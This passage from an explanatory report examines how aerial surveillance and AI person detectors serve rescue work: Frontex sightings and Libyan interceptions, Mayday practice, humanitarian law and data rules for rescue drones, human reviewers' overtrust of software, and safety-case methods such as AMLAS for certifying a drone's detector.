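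The aircraft send live video to Frontex's headquarters in Warsaw, where staff decide when to raise the alarm and whom to tell (Human Rights Watch, 2022). Software that automatically sent each sighting to a fixed list of recipients would raise the same problem.

### Did the sightings lead to interceptions?

On 30 July 2021, a Frontex drone left its usual pattern and circled, probably because it had detected a wooden boat carrying about 20 men. Hours later, a Libyan patrol boat chased it down inside Malta's rescue region. Human Rights Watch and the research group Border Forensics reconstructed the day from flight tracks, official records and testimony. The rescue ship Sea-Watch 3, which came across the interception by chance, had received no alert. Frontex's database listed five boats that its aircraft had detected that day, and Libyan forces took the people on all five back to Libya.

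*Airborne Complicity*, by Border Forensics, also reports that Libyan forces intercepted more boats on days when Frontex aircraft flew more hours. Calm weather could cause some of that correlation, because it lets more boats leave port and makes flying easier. Border Forensics found no correlation between flight hours and the death rate, but that doesn't show that the flights saved nobody. Records that link a particular sighting to a particular interception are better evidence.

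Researchers have compiled such records in several ways. Revue21's *Refoulement des migrants vers la Libye* uses leaked files from Operation Irini, an EU naval mission. taz's *Frontex-Luftüberwachung* (2026) reports a study that Liminal, a research group at the University of Bologna, published in November 2026.

| Account | Period | Interceptions connected with Frontex sightings |
|---|---|---|
| Border Forensics | 2021 | Almost a third of the 32,400 people taken back to Libya |
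| Revue21 | 2019–2024 | At least 452 boats with 23,499 people, taken by Libyan forces |
| taz, on Liminal's study | August 2018–October 2024 | At least 611 boats with 33,107 people, taken to Libya or Tunisia |

These counts overlap, so they should not be added together. Libnanews' *Frontex* (2026) notes that Liminal's study is not a court finding, and that the researchers sometimes had to infer an interception from the type of incident because the record left out where the people landed. Still, all three accounts draw on official records, and they make it very likely that Frontex's sightings contributed to many interceptions. They can't show what would have happened without those sightings. Libyan crews might still have found some of the boats, and others might have sunk.

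Frontex's defence rests mainly on that last possibility. The agency denies cooperating with Libyan authorities "in any capacity" and says the law obliges it to inform their rescue centre about any boat in distress in the Libyan region. Africanews' *EU's border agency has a duty to inform Libya's coast guard* (2024) quotes its director, Hans Leijtens, as saying that not informing them "would be playing with the lives" of the migrants. The agency's human rights officer saw the same dilemma. According to Libya Update's summary of an article in the German magazine Spiegel, the Libyan coast guard might have carried out very few rescues without the boats' positions, while Malta increasingly ignored distress calls.

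The defence is convincing when a Libyan patrol boat is the only vessel that can arrive in time. It is much less convincing when a nearby rescue ship isn't told, as in July 2021, because a duty to inform the responsible centre doesn't forbid informing other ships too.

### Who hears the alarm

Frontex can notify every ship in the area by broadcasting a Mayday relay, a radio message that passes on a distress alert. It reserves these relays for immediate danger, such as a sinking boat or people in the water, and warns that misuse could cause confusion and divert help from other emergencies. That concern is reasonable, but the restriction requires someone to decide from the air how close a boat is to sinking.

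In June 2023, Frontex saw from a plane that the *Adriana*, a fishing boat carrying about 750 people, was badly overcrowded and had no visible life jackets. Staff did not consider the danger immediate because the boat was moving steadily, and Greek authorities already knew about it. Frontex later offered several times to send an aircraft back, but the Greek authorities did not reply. The boat sank the next day, and only 104 people survived. The European Ombudsman found that Frontex had followed the rules and accepted its general approach to Maydays, but criticised the lack of written guidance for staff on when to issue one.

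Frontex now sends Maydays more often. It sent 21 in the central Mediterranean between January 2020 and April 2022, although its aircraft detected 433 boats there in 2021 alone. A Frontex presentation (2026) lists 222 Maydays and 851 sightings for 2025, or about one Mayday for every four sightings. The newer figures cover a wider area, which accounts for some of the increase.

The details Frontex omits from a Mayday can matter as much as whether it sends one. In two cases from July 2025, Frontex's messages gave a boat's position but not its course or speed, according to *Frontex withholds details about people in distress*. The crew of a Sea-Watch plane asked for the missing details both times and got no answer. Civilian rescue ships set out, but the Libyan coast guard reached the people first.

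Suppose a boat can travel at no more than six knots and a rescue ship is three hours away. Without a course or speed, the boat could be anywhere within 18 nautical miles of the reported position:

*search area = π × 18² ≈ 1,000 square nautical miles*

If the message gives the course to within 10 degrees either way and the speed as four to six knots, and the boat doesn't turn, the area shrinks to a slice of a ring:

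*search area = π × (18² − 12²) × 20/360 ≈ 31 square nautical miles*

A crew with the full message can go almost straight to the boat, while a crew without it has about 32 times as much sea to search. Frontex told a member of the European Parliament that its Maydays include course and speed unless it can't determine them reliably. Asked about the two cases, it said that the standard format doesn't require course and speed, and that it couldn't check what its crews had said because it doesn't record its radio traffic. There is no proof that anyone left the details out on purpose, or that the Libyan coast guard received them.

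### What had changed by late 2026

Frontex sent 484 notices of sightings to the Libyan centre in 2025, almost twice as many as the year before, according to *Sea-Watch recovers drowned people in the Mediterranean* (Monroy, 2026). In 2026 it had sent only 158 by August, but Libyan crews picked up the people in 106 of those cases, or 67%. Monroy calls this "almost half", so he may be using a larger total. Notices may have fallen because fewer boats set out.

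Courts have made it somewhat easier to hold Frontex responsible. CJEU's *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025) explains a ruling by the EU's highest court in the case of a Syrian man who says Greek authorities forced him back to sea. The court ruled that judges should have examined the evidence in Frontex's possession. Carlier and Frasca point out in *Time to ring the Bell* (2026) that people whom Libyan forces take back have weaker protection. The European Court of Human Rights declared a case about such an operation inadmissible. In another case, Refugees in Libya's *FM v Frontex*, an EU court has been asked to end part of the surveillance. That case was still pending in August 2026.

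In October 2026, the European Commission proposed giving Frontex more staff and a larger role in returning migrants, according to WAM's *European Commission proposes to reinforce Frontex* (2026). The European Parliament and the EU's member states still have to agree.

A humanitarian drone team that finds a sinking boat can't use neutrality as a reason to keep quiet. It has to alert the responsible rescue coordination centre, but it can send the same details, including course and speed, to every ship able to help. The Libyan coast guard may still arrive first, but the team won't have given it an advantage over the other ships.

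### Rescue technology paid for by armed forces

Armed forces fund much of the technology that could help civilian rescuers. DARPA, for example, presents its triage contest as preparation for both military and civilian disasters. That claim is fair for a single sensor, because a radar that measures breathing works the same way on soldiers and civilians, but it is less convincing for a complete system. One of the contest's two scenarios in 2025 was a night ambush, and neither included a nursing home or a crowded school. Civilian buyers would have to test how well the software handles children, frail people and wheelchair users before saying it serves everyone equally.

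Military funding doesn't by itself end a rescue team's independence. Satellite navigation began as a military project, and aid workers use it every day. The risk arises when an army or supplier keeps some control over the robot, for instance if the robot needs an army's server to work, the army can see its video, or the supplier can switch it off during a dispute. A team that owns the robot, stores the data itself and can operate without the supplier avoids most of this risk.

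How an aircraft appears to people also matters. The Heron drone, a military design, now watches for migrants off Crete. AP's *As Europe readies tougher migration measures, a Greek island sees illegal crossings* (2026) quotes a Frontex official who says it gives Europe "eyes" on threats coming to its borders. Someone on a boat below can't tell whether the crew is looking for a threat or for people in danger. Painting a red cross on such an aircraft would not make its mission humanitarian.

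### Would the law protect a medical robot in war?

The Geneva Conventions require armies to respect and protect medical units and transports. Additional Protocol I of 1977 defines a medical transport as any means of transport assigned exclusively to medical transportation and controlled by a party to the conflict. The definition doesn't mention a driver or crew, so a robot that only carries wounded people or blood supplies could reasonably qualify. A robot that carries ammunition out and casualties back is not exclusively medical.

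A drone that only looks for casualties is harder to classify, because it transports nothing. The Protocol's definition of a medical unit does include searching for the wounded, so the drone might have protection as part of such a unit. But Article 28 sets strict limits on medical aircraft:

- They may not collect or transmit intelligence, or carry equipment intended for that purpose.
- Over enemy-held land or near the front line, they may not search for the wounded unless the other side has agreed beforehand.

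The second rule would prevent many of the flights where a rescue drone seems most useful. The rule exists because the other side can't tell whether an aircraft flying slowly back and forth is looking for wounded people or for targets. The Protocol also requires medical aircraft over these areas to obey an order to land for inspection, which a drone can't do if jamming has cut its radio link.

Some countries, including the United States, have not ratified the Protocol. The First Geneva Convention, which every state has accepted, is stricter in one respect, because it protects medical aircraft only on routes, at heights and at times that the warring sides have agreed on. A rescue team should therefore negotiate the flight and state in the agreement who will receive the images. Without an agreement, a civilian rescue drone is still a civilian object that armies may not lawfully attack, but a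 soldier may have only seconds to decide whether it is carrying medical supplies or a weapon.

### Data rules for a rescue team

The Humanitarian UAV Code of Conduct, which a network of drone operators drew up for aid work, calls for extraordinary caution in conflict zones and for operators to stop collecting or sharing data if doing so would put people at risk. The ICRC's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* has more detailed rules on limiting data to a stated purpose. The ICRC's 2024 policy on artificial intelligence applies the organisation's data-protection rules to AI. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (2023), which coordinates the UN and other aid organisations, includes necessity, proportionality and the destruction of data among the principles in its *Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility*.

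A drone team can limit what it collects to what the search needs mainly by choosing where and how closely to film. In the sharpest of the hurricane images from Florida, each pixel covered 1.65 centimetres of ground, so a face would be only about ten pixels wide. This is too little detail to recognise a stranger, but a neighbour could easily identify someone standing outside their own house. Blurring faces is therefore not enough to hide people's identities if the image keeps its coordinates.

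Limiting the reuse of data means stating its purpose before the flight and refusing any other use afterwards. Without such limits, data shared for a rescue may be used for something else. On 30 July 2021, for example, Alarm Phone, an emergency hotline for people at sea, gave the Italian and Maltese authorities the satellite phone number of a dinghy carrying about 120 people so that they could be rescued. A man on board later reported that the Libyan coast guard had called to ask for their position. Human Rights Watch thinks the Italian or Maltese authorities may have passed on the number but could not confirm it.

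Restricting access protects people only if the right organisations are on the list. Frontex does restrict access, since civilian rescue groups don't receive the sighting reports that it sends to national centres. A rescue team should make that decision separately for each kind of data. It could start with a schedule like this one, in which the periods are only examples:

| Data | Who gets it | When to delete it |
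|---|---|---|
| Position of a possible casualty | Everyone who could reach the person | When the case closes |
| Video | Drone crew and search leader | After 30 days, unless it shows a serious incident |
| Heart rate, breathing and injuries | Medics treating the person | After transfer to the medical record |
| Areas searched, times and conditions | Search planners and later reviewers | Keep, without names or images |

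Deleting all recordings quickly would be a mistake. Frontex's joint operations keep camera images for only 15 days, according to the European Ombudsman, and the agency's rights officer was considering how to respond. A boat's position can lead to an interception within hours, so deleting the video after two weeks does little to protect the people on board but may remove evidence of what happened to them. When someone dies or makes a complaint, the team should lock the relevant recordings and let only the investigators see them.

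Investigators also need to know that the recordings exist. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that an EU court largely upheld Frontex's right to keep surveillance records secret, but found that the agency had wrongly failed to disclose that more than 100 photographs existed. A rescue team could publish a list of its flights and recordings without releasing the images.

### When a casualty cannot consent

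Rescuers don't have to wait for an unconscious woman's consent before a robot films her wounds and measures her pulse. EU data-protection law allows the use of health data to protect the vital interests of someone who is physically unable to consent, and the ICRC's handbook accepts vital interests as a basis for using data in humanitarian work.

That permission covers only what the rescue needs, so the team can't use it to sell the recording to a developer or put her face in a fundraising film. If the team wants to train software on the recording, it should store the recording separately, ask her permission once she has recovered, and delete it if she refuses. If she dies, EU data-protection law no longer applies to her data, though national law may. The team should normally ask her family instead.

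A conscious casualty can answer a request for consent, but a man with a slab across his legs is hardly free to refuse. The ICRC's handbook cautions against relying on consent in emergencies for this reason. The robot should still tell him that it is recording and who will see the video. If he asks it to stop filming his face, the operator can usually point the camera at his injuries instead. Asking him about research can wait until he is safe.

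People who call for help have not agreed to every use of their position either. A man whom Libyan forces intercepted in July 2021 told Human Rights Watch that several people on his boat tried to jump into the sea when they saw the Libyan ship coming. If callers can still speak, whoever takes the call can ask which rescuers they fear and pass that on with the position. The responsible centre still has to know where they are, but it would also know that sending the nearest ship could make some of them jump.

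## Can human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

A common safeguard against all these errors is to leave the final decision to a person, but this works only if that person can notice an error and act on it. Suppose software labels a casualty dead because dust hid the movement of her chest. To correct the label, a medic needs time to check, a view that doesn't come from the same camera, the knowledge that dust causes this error, and the authority to send help against the software's advice. If any of these is missing, the error will probably go uncorrected.

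### A hundred false alarms for one person

Software often cuts large drone photographs into tiles before searching them. Suppose one of 10,000 tiles shows a missing person. The detector has a recall of 90%, meaning that it flags nine in ten of the people present, and it raises false alarms on 1% of empty tiles. The expected numbers are:

*true sightings = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9*

*false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100*

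The supervisor can check these alarms in 34 minutes at 20 seconds each, whereas looking at every tile for five seconds would take 14 hours. But a supervisor who rejected every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time and would get no warning about the one he got wrong. If the supervisor stops halfway through an unsorted list, the chance of finding the missing person falls from 90% to 45%. The list could easily be two or three times as long at an unfamiliar site, given how far false alarms exceeded their target in the Numberz.ai tests.

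Ranking the alarms by confidence helps because a supervisor who stops early will already have seen the best candidates. It helps least with people who are hard to see, such as someone in earth colours who keeps still. The short lists in the same tests rarely included such people. Multiplying the detector's score by the probability of area (the estimated chance that the person is in that part of the search area) would move a faint sighting up the list if it were in a place where planners expected the person to be.

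A short list can make checking very quick. In the Polish rescue of 2021, the software processed 121 photographs from the flight over the missing man and the team checked its hits in a total of 5 minutes 48 seconds (Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues, 2021, *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System*). Analysing all 782 photographs took four and a half hours.

Another way to reduce the operator's workload is to treat strong and weak alarms differently. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a system in which a drone with a high-confidence sighting stops and waits for the operator. If the sighting is weaker, the drone looks again from nearby and sends an alert that expires. If its confidence stays low and the operator is busy, it dismisses the sighting. This saves the operator time, but someone half hidden under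 a bush may trigger only weak alerts, so the drone could dismiss a real person when the operator is busy.

### What reviewers do with the software's marks

The Croatian mountain rescue service can collect more than 2,000 drone images in a day of searching. A person needs 5 to 45 seconds to inspect each one, or about 3 to 25 hours for all of them. *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS* (Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues, 2020) tested whether software could help. The researchers staged searches with people posing as lost, then asked 48 reviewers to inspect images from four missions. The software had marked possible people in two of the missions, and the other two had no marks.

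Reviewers found 72% of the people with the marks and 66% without. They also worked faster, taking 1,110 seconds per mission instead of 1,495. But a smaller share of what they reported was really a person, 46% instead of 53%. (The paper's conclusion claims an improvement here too, which contradicts its own figures.)

The software marked about 90% of the people, but the search as a whole detected only 72%, so the reviewers overlooked or rejected at least a fifth of the people the software had correctly found. Half of the reviewers missed one marked person at the edge of an image. A planner who enters the software's 90% as the probability of detection will therefore be too confident.

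The marks also seem to have drawn attention away from the rest of the image. In one image, the software marked one person and missed another. Among reviewers who saw the plain image, 44% found the missed person, compared with only 19% of those who saw the marked image. Gotovac and colleagues picked this example from the images where reviewers with marks did worst, so it probably exaggerates the usual effect. Still, on the Stolac missions, which experts had rated as very hard, reviewers working without the software's help found 76% of people, while those working with it found 63%.

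These reviewers could at least see the whole image. A supervisor who receives only flagged tiles cannot catch a miss, and an empty alarm list looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector has failed. In the low-light tests in *AegisBench*, the detectors found nobody at any confidence threshold, so even a supervisor willing to check thousands of alarms would not have found anyone.

### The robot in the smoke

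People also follow machines they have reason to doubt, which researchers call overtrust. The best-known demonstration is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot led each participant to a conference room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes it entering the wrong room and driving in circles, controlled by a hidden researcher. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door the participants had come in through.

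All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot. They could reasonably have assumed that someone had programmed it with the safest exit. Following it was harder to justify in a smaller follow-up, where the robot directed six people to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reports that two squeezed in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit.

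Results from other experiments vary widely. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm during experiments with 112 people, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. This confirms that people will follow a robot, but is weaker evidence that they will follow one that has just failed. The same research group's review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), cites only one comparable test of a physical robot by another group, in which the robot persuaded about 12% of evacuees. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that people in the group's computer simulations often ignored the robot and followed the crowd.

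The evacuees in 2016 also differed from supervisors, since most were student volunteers with no map, radio or training with the robot. A closer parallel is an experiment in which people had to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated drone strike. They chose first, then heard a robot's unreliable opinion and could change their minds. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* reports that about 70% of first choices were right, but only about 50% of final ones. Participants took the task seriously, but nobody told them whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn how bad the advice was. A search team that visits each sighting learns which ones were false alarms, but rarely learns what the robot missed.

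### Medics and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Training reduces it but may not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

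Other evidence is less alarming. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Many of the nine tested online workers with no stake in the answer, or experts on unfamiliar tasks. The bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their own jobs. A medic's experience with patients may therefore protect her only where the robot's task resembles her own, and judging a casualty from a drone's video is a different skill from judging one in person.

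*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experiment on urgent treatment. In 12 simulated cases, 35 trauma clinicians had a limited time to decide whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked through some cases without help, some with a display summarising the patient's signs, and some with the summary and a recommendation at the end. The recommendation was deliberately wrong a quarter of the time. Clinicians were right about 55% of the time without help and 64% to 68% of the time with the summary and recommendation, depending on when they answered, and they took no longer. The summary alone brought no statistically significant improvement.

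Wrong recommendations could have caused surprisingly few errors, at most eight in the 71 decisions where clinicians saw one. Clinicians gave a wrong answer in 34 of those decisions, but in 26 they had already chosen that answer before seeing the recommendation. Correct recommendations also had limited influence because clinicians often kept their first answer. In 51 decisions they kept a wrong answer after seeing the right one, and in 15 they switched to the right one. Answers given before any recommendation appeared were also more accurate in the cases that had one, so the recommendations probably can't explain the whole gain in accuracy.

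Studies of triage itself provide less evidence about errors. The results reported from DARPA's 2026 final show how many casualties medics and robots found, but not how many wrong labels medics corrected. In the drone-triage test in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), AI help lowered participants' average rating of mental demand from 2.29 to 1.43. That is welcome if the software removed tedious work, but it could also mean that people checked less. In *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), 15 of the 25 emergency clinicians interviewed worried that AI would add to their mental load or distract them.

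### Four ways to build in a check

**Judge first, then see the advice.** This gives the supervisor an opinion to compare with the machine's. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people who judged first gained 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, the advice improves accuracy overall if it is right more than 26% of the time:

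*4.8 ÷ (13.4 + 4.8) = 26%*

Students lost 9.6 points to wrong advice and gained 13.0 from correct advice, so for them the figure is 42%. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but in triage some are worse than others. Making a first judgement before seeing the advice also failed in the drone-strike experiment, so it gives little protection if people abandon that judgement easily. Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which delaying the advice made people less likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. In another study, non-experts under time pressure were faster and about equally accurate when they saw the advice first. If each first judgement takes 30 seconds, twenty casualties take ten extra minutes, unless the medic was going to examine them all anyway.

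**The display should show the evidence and the uncertainty.** A supervisor can do more with "no chest movement seen; dust in view for 8 of 10 seconds" than with "dead, 85%". Reading the longer message takes a few seconds. But Mastrianni and colleagues report that explanations have reduced reliance on wrong advice in some studies and increased it in others. The quality of the evidence also depends on the software that selects it. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested about 200 people on each of four face-recognition algorithms and found that they were worst at rejecting false matches from the algorithm whose false matches looked most like true ones. Supervisors may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors after a rescue service installs a better detector, so the service should test the people and the new software together.

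**Checking unflagged images** is the only one of the four designs that directly targets misses in a photo search, but random sampling is a slow way to do it. In the example with 10,000 tiles, looking at 500 random unflagged tiles for five seconds each takes 42 minutes, and if the detector missed the person, the sample has only a 5% chance of including her. Checking unflagged images from the likeliest areas is a better use of that time. Random samples are more useful for estimating the miss rate when an area holds many people, such as a flooded town. If the images are too dark for a human reviewer as well as the detector, the team needs another sensor.

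A second person can also check, but two people who see the same marks may share a blind spot. The table uses the results of Gotovac and colleagues and assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, which is optimistic because some people are hard for anyone to see.

| Reviewers | Total working time | Share of people found | Chance of finding the person the software missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with marks | 19 minutes | 72% | 19% |
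| One without marks | 25 minutes | 66% | 44% |
| Two with marks | 37 minutes | 92% | 34% |
| One with and one without | 43 minutes | 90% | 55% |
| Two without marks | 50 minutes | 88% | 69% |

Giving the second reviewer plain images takes six minutes longer than giving both reviewers images with the software's marks. With this method, reviewers find about as many people overall and are much better at finding the one the software missed. They can work at the same time, so the main requirement is a second trained person.

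No rescue service can have a person check every decision the software makes. Checks make most sense for the labels "dead" and "area clear", because both stop people from looking again. If the software labels four of twenty casualties dead, a medic who spends a minute with each needs four minutes plus walking time. That is too long if someone nearby is bleeding severely, but a second person could review the video at once and send the medic only to doubtful cases. For "area clear", the second person should review the images and also ask what the sensors could have detected there.

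### What dog handlers know

Rescuers already work with search dogs, which can't explain themselves and sense things that people can't. Mott and Williams, in *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search*, interviewed three people who handle these dogs in the mountains. Handlers learn which conditions make a dog do badly, such as a hot, dry day, when scent rises and is harder to follow. They also learn to read the dog's behavior. One dog used to sit down when it lost a scent and wait for the wind to change, but its handler sometimes missed this sign.

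Dog handlers build this knowledge partly through double-blind tests, in which neither the handler nor the tester knows where the hidden person is. The handler can't read the right answer into the dog's behaviour, and the tester can't give it away. A drone operator could train the same way, with volunteers hidden in drab clothes and in both good and poor light. But a software update can change a detector overnight, while a dog changes slowly over years with one handler, so the operator would have to repeat at least some of the tests after each update.

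The handlers worried most about trusting the dog too little. One estimated from memory that when a team makes a mistake and fails to find someone, nine times out of ten it is because the handler didn't trust the dog. Three handlers can't represent the profession, but the estimate is a reason not to train supervisors only to be suspicious. The reviewers in Croatia also missed many people because they rejected or overlooked correct marks.

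Better evidence can also help dog handlers. *KHAIT* (2025) tested AI-powered cameras for search dogs and augmented-reality headsets for their handlers, with five responders and four dogs at a training site. With the equipment, the teams took 22% less time to locate people posing as survivors. The size of the gain is uncertain because so few teams took part.

People who know when to trust an alert must also be able to act on it. At two in the morning, one search-dog handler radioed that he was 98% confident his dog was following a missing woman towards a mountain divide. Witnesses had last seen her going the opposite way. Command didn't believe him and ordered him back, citing safety. The woman had gone towards the divide, and she died before anyone found her. The order may still have been right, because commanders also have to protect searchers working in the dark.

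The same handler thought command would not have questioned a robot "for a second". If he is right, rescuers who doubt a robot's report will find it harder to reject than a dog's. Clinicians in the experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues similarly worried that they could lose their colleagues' trust or face legal trouble if they ignored the AI, and a surgical resident said that contradicting it might be more frightening in a real emergency. A rescue service could state in advance who may overrule the software. It could also ask for a reason when someone accepts a "dead" label, as well as when someone rejects it, so that agreeing with the software is not always less work.

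## How can anyone show that such a system is safe enough to use?

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power justify a potentially dangerous system with a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The setting matters because a drone that is safe enough to search a dry hillside in daylight may be useless in a smoky street at night.

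*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For a rescue drone, one claim might be that its detector finds at least 90% of visible people. The evidence might be a test with 300 volunteers, and the argument would explain why those volunteers resemble people in a real disaster.

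That argument is often the weakest part. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the UK's defence laboratory, recommend listing "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A field test in which the detector found only 75% of people would contradict the claim directly. If the volunteers in a successful test turned out to have worn bright vests, the claim might still be true, but that test would no longer support it.

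### A drone that ranks possible survivors

A fire service might want to use a two-kilogram drone after earthquakes. The drone flies over streets and rubble in daylight and light wind, marks possible survivors in the open, and sends a ranked list of positions to a ground team of six. The team's leader decides where they go. The safety case doesn't cover people inside buildings or under rubble, so nobody may treat an empty list as evidence that a collapsed building is empty.

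The service then lists what could go wrong and derives a requirement that someone can check. The numbers here are only examples:

| Hazard | Possible cause | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Lost radio link or a gust of wind | Stay at least 6 metres from people | Flights with deliberately triggered faults |
| Missed survivor | Drab clothes or shade | Find 90% of people who are at least half visible | Tests at sites the developers have never seen |
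| Wrong order | Someone waving ranks above someone lying still | Put the most urgent casualty in the top three in 90% of staged scenes | Scenes that medics ranked beforehand |
| Rescuers sent into danger | The list ignores an unstable wall | Show known danger zones beside every position | Exercises with structural engineers |
| Living person marked dead | No movement visible from the air | Have no "dead" label | Inspection of the software and display |
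| Drone not used | Flat battery or needless warnings | Take off within ten minutes at 95% of call-outs | Call-out records |

A design change can sometimes improve safety more than a test can, as with the fifth hazard. This drone can't measure breathing from its search height, so its software should report "no movement seen" and leave a medic to determine whether the person is dead. The service still has to test how the ground team responds to that message, because a tired rescuer might read it as "dead". Placing people reported this way near the top of the list until someone checks them would reduce that risk.

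The ranking requirement is the hardest to justify. It needs a correct answer for every staged scene, and medics may have good reasons to disagree about it. The safety case should therefore include the scenes they disagreed on, since leaving them out would make the software look more reliable than it is.

### The risk of leaving the drone behind

A fire service that never flies its drones avoids collisions, but some people may wait longer for help. Lee and colleagues argue that an explicit baseline makes an AI system's risks easier to compare. They also point out that existing practice used as a baseline may never have been formally certified. Here the baseline is the same ground team without a drone, and few services know how many people such a team misses.

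Suppose ten survivors are lying in the open across a damaged district, and a team on foot would reach five before dark. With the drone, the team reaches three of the other five. But the drone misses a woman in a side street whom the team would have reached without it, so the team puts off searching that street and doesn't reach her. The total number of survivors reached rises from five to seven.

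A service that waited to fly until the detector missed fewer than 1% of people would lose that gain. But a safety case that reported only the gain of two would leave out the woman who lost her chance. Her case is a reason to change the procedure, for example by having someone walk quickly through streets where the drone found nobody. The comparison must also account for the rescuers who operate the drone, because if two of the six stay at the controls, the other four cover less ground.

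### AMLAS and the person detector

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. Applied to the drone's person detector, they would look like this:

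1. **Scoping.** The team works out which part of each hazard the detector must control. It takes other safeguards into account, including a human reviewer, but also that reviewer's tendency to trust the software too much.
2. **Safety requirements.** "Find survivors" becomes a set of measurable targets for the detector, including how well it must work in different light and with people in different poses.
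3. **Data.** The team collects images that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and divides them into three sets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for independent verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train several versions, choose one and record why. Their log should say who set the detection threshold and how many false alarms they accepted to avoid a miss.
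5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen version against every requirement, with images the developers have never seen.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the detector on the drone, tests the two together and monitors whether the assumptions behind the earlier tests still hold.

The second stage is easy to get wrong. One example in the guidance requires a detector to identify people with at least 0.93 accuracy. Software that never reported anyone would meet this requirement in a search, because almost every image tile is empty. A rescue service should set separate limits for missed people and false alarms, which fits the guidance's warning against relying on a single measure.

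For the third stage, Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect verification data to look for realistic images that make the detector fail. If developers saw those images, they could fix the particular failures without fixing the general weakness. The guidance also describes a model for detecting kidney failure that hospitals would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. A drone team that recruits its volunteers from a fire station could similarly end up with too little data on children and frail people.

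Some advice for road vehicles works badly for rescue drones. In one example, a car's detector is right in 80% of frames, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But a survivor under a tree may be visible in only one frame, through a gap in the leaves, and a majority vote would discard that sighting. A rescue drone should keep it and look again.

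AMLAS takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian detector in an automatic braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces. A small volunteer rescue team could hardly assemble them alone, so the manufacturer would have to do most of the work and let the team inspect the result.

### SACE and the rest of the rescue

AMLAS assumes that the right safety requirements for the whole system are already set. Its companion guidance, SACE, covers how to set them. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an eight-stage, iterative method for systems that can make decisions without direct human control. The stages cover, in order, the operating context, hazardous scenarios, a safe way of operating, requirements, design, failures, use outside the intended context, and verification.

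The drone can fail people even when its detector works. Suppose it flies over 95% of the survivors in the open, its detector finds 90% of those, a reviewer accepts 80% of the correct sightings, and 95% of the accepted sightings lead rescuers to the right place:

*0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 65%*

Improving the detector from 90% to 99% would raise the result to 71%. Improving the review from 80% to 95% would raise it to 77%, probably for less money, but a team that studied only the detector would not discover this.

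SACE is for environments that are complex but known, so it doesn't fully fit disaster work. A fire service can list rubble, dust and crowds before an earthquake, but not everything that will be on a particular street. SACE's stage on use outside the intended context therefore matters more for this drone than for a train on a fixed track.

### How many trials are enough?

To claim with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of people, a team needs 299 independent trials without a miss. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of finding everyone in *n* trials would be:

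*chance of no misses = 0.99ⁿ*

With 299 trials this falls just below 5%, so a perfect result would be surprising unless the true rate were lower. The number of trials depends on the claim, and one miss raises it considerably:

| Claimed miss rate | Trials needed with no miss | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |

A good detector can fail this test. One that misses only 0.5% of people has a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. Its developers may want to repeat the test, but even a detector with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The team must therefore fix the number of trials in advance and report every attempt. The fire service's requirement to find 90% of visible people is more realistic for today's detectors, and 20 misses in 300 trials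 would be evidence that a detector meets it.

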